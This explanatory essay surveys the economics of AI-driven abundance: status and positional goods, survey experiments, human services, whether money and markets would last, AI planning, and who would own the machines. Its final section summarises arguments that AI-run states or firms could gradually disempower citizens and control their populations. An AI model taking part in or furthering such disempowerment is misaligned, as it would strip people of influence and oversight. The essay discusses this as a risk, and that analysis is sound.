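Each step has drawn objections. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, disputes the first. As material goods become plentiful, people may well value status more by comparison, but the price of status also rises relative to other things, which could lead them to seek less of it. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods are limited but thinks Hirsch was needlessly gloomy about this. Tyssedal notes that supply is often only nearly fixed. A suburb can usually take a few more houses, so one buyer's gain need not be another's loss.

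Hirsch accepted that growth had fed, clothed and housed people, so his argument is better read as a warning about the limits of what growth can do for people who already have those things. Read that way, it extends the problem of the beachfront plot to leading jobs and elite universities. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, attacks a cruder claim, that growth does nothing except push up the price of positional goods.

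### How much do people care about rank?

Keynes conceded that the wish to be above others might have no limit. In *Is more always better?*, Solnick and Hemenway (1998) asked 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year and others $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000. About half chose the first, giving up half their income to earn more than others. Far fewer made the equivalent choice about holidays. In another survey that used the same incomes, 33 per cent chose to be ahead, but 48 per cent did when every income was quadrupled. That fits Hirsch's view that rank matters more as people get richer.

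Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put a similar question to 1,552 people in Germany. Respondents chose between earning €3,000 a month while others earned €2,000 and earning €4,000 while others earned €6,000. About a third (32.8 per cent) chose the lower income that put them ahead. For leisure, 25.3 per cent chose rank. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose rank than chose the larger amount. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose rank.

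*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?*, a critical review, argues that the answers depend on how researchers set up the survey, and that people's actual choices show more interest in real income. Respondents may also suspect that richer neighbours would outbid them for good homes, even though the question holds prices fixed. They could then choose the higher rank without caring about status.

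Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, used real purchases instead. In one study, they asked people how much they would pay for a specially designed T-shirt. When the experimenters announced that they would bar some participants at random from buying it, the others offered nearly 50 per cent more. In another, 100 people bid for an art print, and the median offer rose by 50 per cent when only 60 of them, chosen at random, could buy.

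The researchers also ran auctions. Four people bidding after two others were excluded offered nearly 60 per cent more than six people bidding with nobody excluded, despite having fewer rivals. The effect disappeared when bidders knew that the excluded people wanted the item less than they did. This suggests that people enjoyed having what others wanted and couldn't get. Imas says in *What will be scarce?* that offers roughly doubled, which is well above the 50 per cent in the paper.

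Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, later studied AI art with Graelin Mandel. They sold physical prints, telling some buyers that a person had made the picture and others that AI had been involved. Buyers valued a human-made print 44 per cent more if it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21 per cent more. On Patel's podcast, Imas went further and said that the number of copies made no difference to the price of AI prints. Either way, buyers seem to have thought that anyone could reproduce AI art.

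People do not always pay more for human work. The economist Martin Abel and a co-author gave people a short story labelled as the work of either a human or an AI. Readers rated it lower when they thought AI had written it, but were willing to pay just as much to finish it. Even the 36 per cent who said they valued human writing more did not pay more for it. A print that nobody else owns may offer an exclusivity that a story does not.

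### Human services or new machine-made goods?

Imas believes spending will move to what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on a human providing them. The sector includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and art. A doctor might leave every other task to AI but still deliver the diagnosis in person because patients will pay for that.

Imas bases his forecast on what happened to farming, which employed about 40 per cent of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2 per cent now. Food became cheap, people became richer, and they spent more on other things. He cites research by Diego Comin, Danial Lashkari and Martí Mestieri attributing over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices. In 2022 the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest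 fifth, and the gap was much wider for eating out, entertainment and education. Imas also points to Starbucks, which tried to run its cafes with fewer workers and more machines, decided this was a mistake and hired more baristas.

Phil Trammell thinks that predictions of what people will buy once machines make everything cheap leave out products nobody has invented yet. He imagines an economist in Mongolia around 1400, who might predict that people will spend nearly all their money on singers because they can use only so many horses, yurts and pots of yogurt. People instead spent it on cars, films and air travel, and singers still receive a tiny share. Trammell expects AI to keep inventing new products like these, though he says it might not.

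In a reply to Imas's essay, Trammell also questions the comparison between rich and poor households, because both can choose only from what exists today. A medieval English lord with 40 times the average income spent heavily on servants, but we can learn little from that about how an American on $40,000 spends money now.

Trammell's objection is strong because growth has always brought new products as well as higher incomes. A study by Samuel Goldberg and H. Tai Lam, described by Stanford Graduate School of Business, is some early evidence for it. When an online image marketplace allowed AI-generated art, customers had more choice and bought more, while some human sellers lost out. But people who buy stock images mostly want a picture for a website and may not care who made it, whereas parents probably care whether a teacher is human. Imas himself says economists lack the data to settle this,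 since nobody has measured how much people would pay to keep a human involved in most jobs.

The two disagree about who will receive the money, but neither expects people to run out of things to buy.

### If machines made everything for nothing

Vincenzo Alfano and Pietro Maffettone, an economist and a philosopher, imagine a machine that can produce any good, and almost any service, at no cost. While only some people have one, the goods it makes become free and human work becomes relatively expensive. Once everybody has one, ordinary prices fall to zero and firms have no reason to exist.

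Designer trainers would then no longer impress people, because anyone could copy them. Alfano and Maffettone think people would turn to things that take human time, which would still be scarce. Someone who wanted a hand-sewn coat to show off would have to offer the tailor something the machine could not make, such as an hour of their own work. The tailor might not want that person's services, so people would still find money useful.

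The argument depends on people continuing to seek status through what they consume, and on others being able to tell a hand-sewn coat from a perfect copy. People might instead seek status through skills such as chess, without spending money or hiring anyone.

A more hopeful reply is that people can compete for status in many separate activities. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that differences in self-esteem would be smaller in a society with no shared view of which achievements matter most. If everyone competes in ten activities with unrelated rankings instead of one, the share of people in the top tenth of at least one rises from 10 per cent to about 65 per cent (1 − 0.9^10). People can do better still by choosing activities that suit them. It doesn't seem to matter much that machines are better, since chess has thrived for decades after computers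 overtook the world champion.

Real status ladders are less separate than this. Talents, looks and confidence help in many activities, and most people know that a famous actor has more status than the best bowler in the village. More ladders would make low rank easier to bear, but they would not let everyone be admired by the same large audience. They also would not relieve natural scarcity, since the bowling champion and the chess champion may both want the same house by the sea.

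Abundance might also leave people with too little reason to do anything. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), the philosopher John Danaher welcomes the end of most paid work but worries that machines will cut the link between human effort and results that matter. He thinks people could find meaning in games and other worlds they create. Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) considers a world where technology can do everything better than people. Bostrom suggests that people could adopt goals that require their own effort, such as winning a game by its rules, and that some older purposes would survive, such as keeping a promise or carrying on a tradition.

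## Whether money and markets would last, and who would own the output

Elon Musk has become more definite about the end of money. At the Washington forum in November 2025, he said it would come "if you go out long enough", though electricity and mass would still be constraints (Rogelberg, 2026, *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be …*). In July 2026, he told The Economist that AI and robots would produce so much by 2036 that money wouldn't matter, because people want it only for the goods and services it buys (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*).

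Two months later, at the White House, Musk predicted a "universal high income". He has used the phrase since 2023, but he did not explain at that time how it differs from a basic income, as Kanchwala (2026) notes in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*. A high income is also hard to reconcile with his prediction of the end of money, since it is useful only if there are things to buy. The two predictions could both come true if the income came first and money fell out of use later, or if Musk means a right to goods rather than cash.

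Musk has offered two arguments. The first, described in *Despite his new trillionaire status, Elon Musk says money ‘will stop being …’* (Rogelberg 2026), is that output will grow faster than the money supply, so prices will fall until nobody needs currency. Economists relate these quantities by the equation *MV* = *PY*, where *M* is the amount of money, *V* the number of times a year each dollar changes hands, *P* the price level and *Y* output. If output grows tenfold while *M* and *V* stay the same, prices fall by 90 per cent. People then spend as many dollars as before, but each dollar buys ten times as much. Falling prices therefore make money more valuable unless they reach zero. Central banks could also create more money, whether people or machines did the work.

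Musk also argues that money is "a database for labor allocation" and that nobody will need it once machines do the work. Wages help allocate labor, but prices also allocate electricity and materials, which Musk himself expects to stay limited.

### The Culture

Musk takes his picture of a world without money from the Culture, a civilisation in the novels of the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks. Banks's *A few notes on The Culture* (1994) describes thirty trillion people living mostly on artificial worlds. Machines make everything, and people work only as a hobby. AIs called Minds, far more intelligent than humans, run the ships and habitats, and citizens can call a referendum on anything. Banks told The Courier that having money is a sign of poverty in the Culture.

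The Culture deals with scarce land by building more. Its people live on Orbitals, rings about three million kilometres across. Banks calculates that the matter in one Earth would make 1,500 of them, each with twenty times the Earth's surface, though he admits that no real material may be strong enough.

Even so, Banks did not think everything would be plentiful. In *Look to Windward* (2000), more people want tickets to a concert than can have them. To get a seat, they invite people they dislike to dinner, go camping with them and agree to pregnancies. Soon they are trading promises of future favours, which a character says "sounds remarkably like money". JLW (2016), who quotes the passage on a blog about economics in science fiction, reads it as a failure to erase money fully. The reasoning is sound, because the holder of a free ticket has a reason to trade it if it is worth more to someone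 else, though a novel can't prove an economic claim.

Musk also leaves out Banks's politics. The Culture has no private property, and Banks complained that American libertarians who liked the books had missed this. The Adam Smith Institute, which favours free markets, quotes his complaint in *It's not Elon Musk with the misunderstanding here* and replies that capitalism might be the way to reach such a society. Even if so, the novels don't support the idea that money could disappear while a few people still owned the machines.

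### One hundred homes by the sea

People use money to pay for things, to save and to compare costs. If most goods were free, people would make far fewer payments, but they would still need money for the rest, such as the hand-sewn coat in Alfano and Maffettone's example.

People would also save less. Much saving today is for old age, illness or job loss, and free food, housing and care would remove most of the need for it. Some people would still save for a rare house or to leave something to their children.

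The need to compare costs would probably last longest. Anyone deciding whether a tonne of copper should go into a hospital or a data centre needs a common measure of what each choice gives up. But this measure could be a number in a planner's computer that citizens never see or spend.

Suppose nearly everything is free, but 10,000 people want one of 100 seafront homes. Of those people, 200 long to live by the sea and the rest would merely like to.

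In an auction, if everyone has the same income, the people who most want to live by the sea will outbid the rest and get all 100 homes. If the homes belong to the public and sell for $500,000 each, the sale raises $50 million, enough to pay each of the 10,000 people $5,000, including those who miss out on a home. If incomes are very unequal, the homes go to rich people, including some who only mildly want them.

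A lottery gives everyone the same 1 per cent chance of a home, so on average only two homes go to the 200 people who want them most. If winners can sell, the keenest people will buy from them, which brings back the market and gives the proceeds to people who were lucky in the draw.

A waiting list favors people who joined early. If each household stays for 20 years, five homes become free each year, and the last of the 9,900 people on the list would wait 1,980 years. A physical queue would be shorter, but only because people would give up. The time people spent standing in it would benefit nobody, whereas the money paid in an auction goes to someone.

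Non-tradable points come closest to an auction among equals. Everyone gets the same number each year and can bid them for scarce things, but can't sell them or give them away. One person can save up for a home by the sea while others spend their points on concerts. Feeding America, a network of food banks, introduced a similar system in 2005. It had been offering donated food to whichever food bank was next in line, but began letting food banks bid for it with a made-up currency called shares, which they could save for the food they lacked.

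Points that people can save and spend at varying prices are a kind of money. They differ from dollars mainly in that people can't use them to pay each other or build up a fortune by trading. A society might well prefer them for that reason. To abolish prices altogether, it would have to distribute goods by lottery or queue and stop people from trading what they received.

### Could AI plan an economy?

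AI might still make prices unnecessary for producers, even if consumers kept them. In 1920, the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises said that socialist planners could not work out costs, and economists have since argued about whether planners could replace markets. Engineers may know that they can build a bridge with more steel and less labour, or the reverse. To tell which is less wasteful, they must know what else the steel and labour could do. In a market, they can compare prices. Mises argued that if the state owned all the steelworks and machines, nobody would trade them, so they would have no real prices.

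Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner answered that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them when a good ran short and lowering them when it piled up. Friedrich Hayek replied in 1945 that the board would never have the knowledge it needed. Much of that knowledge is held by people on the spot, such as a shipper who knows which lorry will be half empty tomorrow, and it may be out of date before it reaches the board.

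Economic planners face separate problems of computation, knowledge and incentives. AI helps most with computation, which means working out the best use of millions of inputs once the facts are known.

It also helps with knowledge, though less completely. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI can turn what local people know into data that a head office can use. A shopkeeper once knew best which customer liked peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn this from its tills. As early as the 1980s, a computer system at Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples.

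Brynjolfsson and Hitzig model a firm with *N* sites, of which its headquarters can keep track of *K*. Let λ be the number of times more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters coordinates the sites, and α the share of its uncoordinated value that the manager could produce alone. If all the sites are alike, central ownership is sure to be more efficient when:

λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

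In a chain of 100 cafés with α at 0.2, if headquarters can keep track of only 25 cafés, central ownership is sure to be better only once coordination makes effort about 4.8 times as valuable. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, that threshold falls to about 1.2 times. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore expect larger firms and less freedom for local managers.

The economist Avi Goldfarb doubts that this tells us much about socialism. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that knowledge can also move the other way. Much of a franchise's expertise in marketing and supply is at headquarters, and AI could give it to a single restaurant owner, who might then do without the chain. This is a good point, and running an economy with no market prices is also very different from running a chain of cafés, which can look up the market price of flour.

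Some of the knowledge a planner needs may not exist before people trade. For example, people may not know how much they would give up for a home by the sea until they have to choose. Minton argues in *The Hayekian knowledge problem is epistemic, not computational* that even a superhuman AI therefore could not collect this knowledge. The AI company Thinking Machines made a similar argument in July 2026. The economics blogger DBx (2026) quoted the passage and added that AI could no more replace markets than an abacus could. That claim goes too far, because an AI planner could learn a lot by offering people choices and watching what they did, though it would then be using something very like prices.

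Incentives are a harder problem. If a planner asks the 10,000 people how badly they want a seafront home, they all have a reason to exaggerate. An auction discourages this because the winner has to pay. Soviet factory managers had similar reasons to mislead planners about how much they could produce. AI managers might be more honest, if their designers could make them so, but consumers would still have a reason to exaggerate. Better computing also can't settle whose wishes should count for more.

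Markets could also survive if the state owned everything. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, describes a possible economy in which AI entrepreneurs compete and respond to prices while the state owns all the capital and pays citizens in cash. Who owns the machines is therefore a separate question from whether money survives, and it matters more for most people.

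### Who would own the machines?

In 2021, Altman proposed an American Equity Fund that would divide its proceeds among all adult citizens. Each year it would take 2.5 per cent of the value of large companies, payable in their own shares, and 2.5 per cent of the value of all private land, payable in dollars.

Altman started with $50 trillion of companies and $30 trillion of land, and assumed that both would double in value in ten years but lose 15 per cent because of his proposed 2.5 per cent tax. That leaves $136 trillion, on which the tax would raise $3.4 trillion, or about $13,600 for each of 250 million adults, close to the $13,500 he gives. On these figures, about $8,500 would come as shares, which people would have to sell to pay for food.

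In 2021, $13,500 was just above the official poverty line for a person living alone. It was not enough to live well on unless prices fell a lot, which Altman expected them to do. But the part paid in shares would grow with the value of companies, so if AI made them ten times as valuable, the shares would be worth about $85,000 a year. Rogelberg reports that Altman has since turned from basic income to "collective ownership". The change is smaller than it sounds, because his original plan already included shares.

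Trammell and Patel explain why sharing ownership would matter much more than it does now. Until now, adding machines has also made workers more valuable, because a hammer is of little use without someone to hold it. That kept wages rising and limited the owners' share of income. If robots can hold the hammers, owners can keep adding machines without needing more workers, and nearly all income eventually goes to the owners.

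Wealth is already much more unequal than income. Trammell and Patel give Gini coefficients for the United States of 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth, where 0 means everyone has the same amount and 1 means one person has everything. The richest 1 per cent of households own 54 per cent of the shares held by households, and the poorer half own 1 per cent. The rich also tend to save more and earn better returns. If two fortunes start out equal and one grows by 10 per cent a year while the other grows by 8 per cent, the first will be more than six times as large after a century.

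Trammell and Patel therefore propose a steep tax on capital, ideally worldwide. Taxing natural resources alone would not raise enough, since they earn only about 5 per cent of global income, not counting urban land. Trammell and Patel also warn that capital would become harder to tax as returns rise. At a return of 5 per cent a year, investors who put all their new money into a low-tax country need about ten years to build up twice as much capital there as in a high-tax one, but at 100 per cent they need only one year. Altman's plan also faces this serious difficulty, although he suggests taxing companies according to where they make their sales.

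In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the technology writer Ben Thompson questions whether it would matter who owned the robots if they met everyone's material desires. He also doubts that today's property laws would survive such a change, and expects people to keep paying for human company, art and podcasts.

The weakness of Thompson's first argument is that robots able to serve everyone might not be used that way. The world already grows enough food for everybody, yet hundreds of millions of people go hungry. Thompson is right, however, that plenty for all does not require equality. If output per person grew tenfold, a tenth of it could give everybody today's average standard of living, even if the rich kept most of the rest. But the rich or a government would have to hand over that tenth.

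### A smaller share of a larger economy

Wages may not fall for some time, even if labour's share of income does. In *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, Tabarrok (2026) points to the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario for 2030, in which labour's share drops from 60 per cent to about 45 per cent, but the economy is 32 per cent larger than it would have been without AI. Workers as a group would therefore earn about as much as they would have without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60).

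This total doesn't show the large losses for some workers. People in cognitive jobs earn less in the scenario while others earn more, and restoring the total pay of cognitive jobs would take about 9 per cent of GDP. The total also doesn't show that owners receive all the growth. If the economy without AI is 100, owners' income rises from 40 to about 73 while workers' income stays at 60.

Tabarrok thinks the losses are manageable. Over ten years, many accountants will retire, and young people can train as nurses instead. Governments could also tax consumption more and wages less. He points out that a government can raise support quickly, as when American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 per cent of GDP in 2020. But this was much less than 9 per cent, and Congress meant it to be temporary.

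If automation went further, the same arithmetic implies that keeping total wages unchanged would require an economy 0.60/*s* times as large as it would have been without AI, where *s* is labour's new share. At a share of 10 per cent, the economy would have to be six times as large, and at 1 per cent, sixty times. Growth as fast as Binder's could achieve that for a while, but if labour's share kept falling towards zero, the economy would have to keep growing fast enough to offset the decline.

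### Would people keep the power to claim a share?

Altman's dividend and Trammell and Patel's tax both need a government willing to collect the money. The investor Vinod Khosla replied to Musk that money would stop mattering in 2036 "only if the politics permits", Lichtenberg reports. The economist Ioana Marinescu told Fortune she worries that those who gain from AI will ask why they should pay for other people's problems.

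Some writers fear that most people would lose the means to insist on a share of what AI produces. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, in the essay series "The Intelligence Curse" (2025), compare AI with oil. Rulers who live on oil money depend less on taxpayers and skilled workers, and many have neglected schools and suppressed opposition. They argue that governments and companies living on the output of AI would have as little reason to look after people.

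The paper "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, extends this beyond the economy. States need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives citizens influence between elections. If AI took over all these roles, governments could slowly stop serving people, even without a coup.

Trammell and Patel reply that power can also come from the ability to cause damage, and that AI may give more people that ability by making weapons easier to build. A commenter who helped write "Gradual Disempowerment" answers that biological weapons threaten people much more than they threaten a state run by machines. Such a state might also see a dangerous population as something to control. It is hard to see how such threats could support a stable democracy.

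The treatment of retired people is a more hopeful precedent. Few employers need their work, yet the United States spends about 5 per cent of GDP on their pensions and related benefits, because the law entitles them to the money and they vote. Norway offers another precedent, having put its oil revenue into a public fund and remained a democracy. But no government has yet had to decide what to give a whole population it did not need. Norway was already a well-run democracy when it found oil, and pensioners live in countries that still depend on everyone else's work.

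These cases suggest that people would do better to secure their share of the output while employers and governments still need them. Shares that citizens already owned would probably be harder to take away than a payment politicians had to approve each year, though a government that no longer depended on its citizens could take the shares too.
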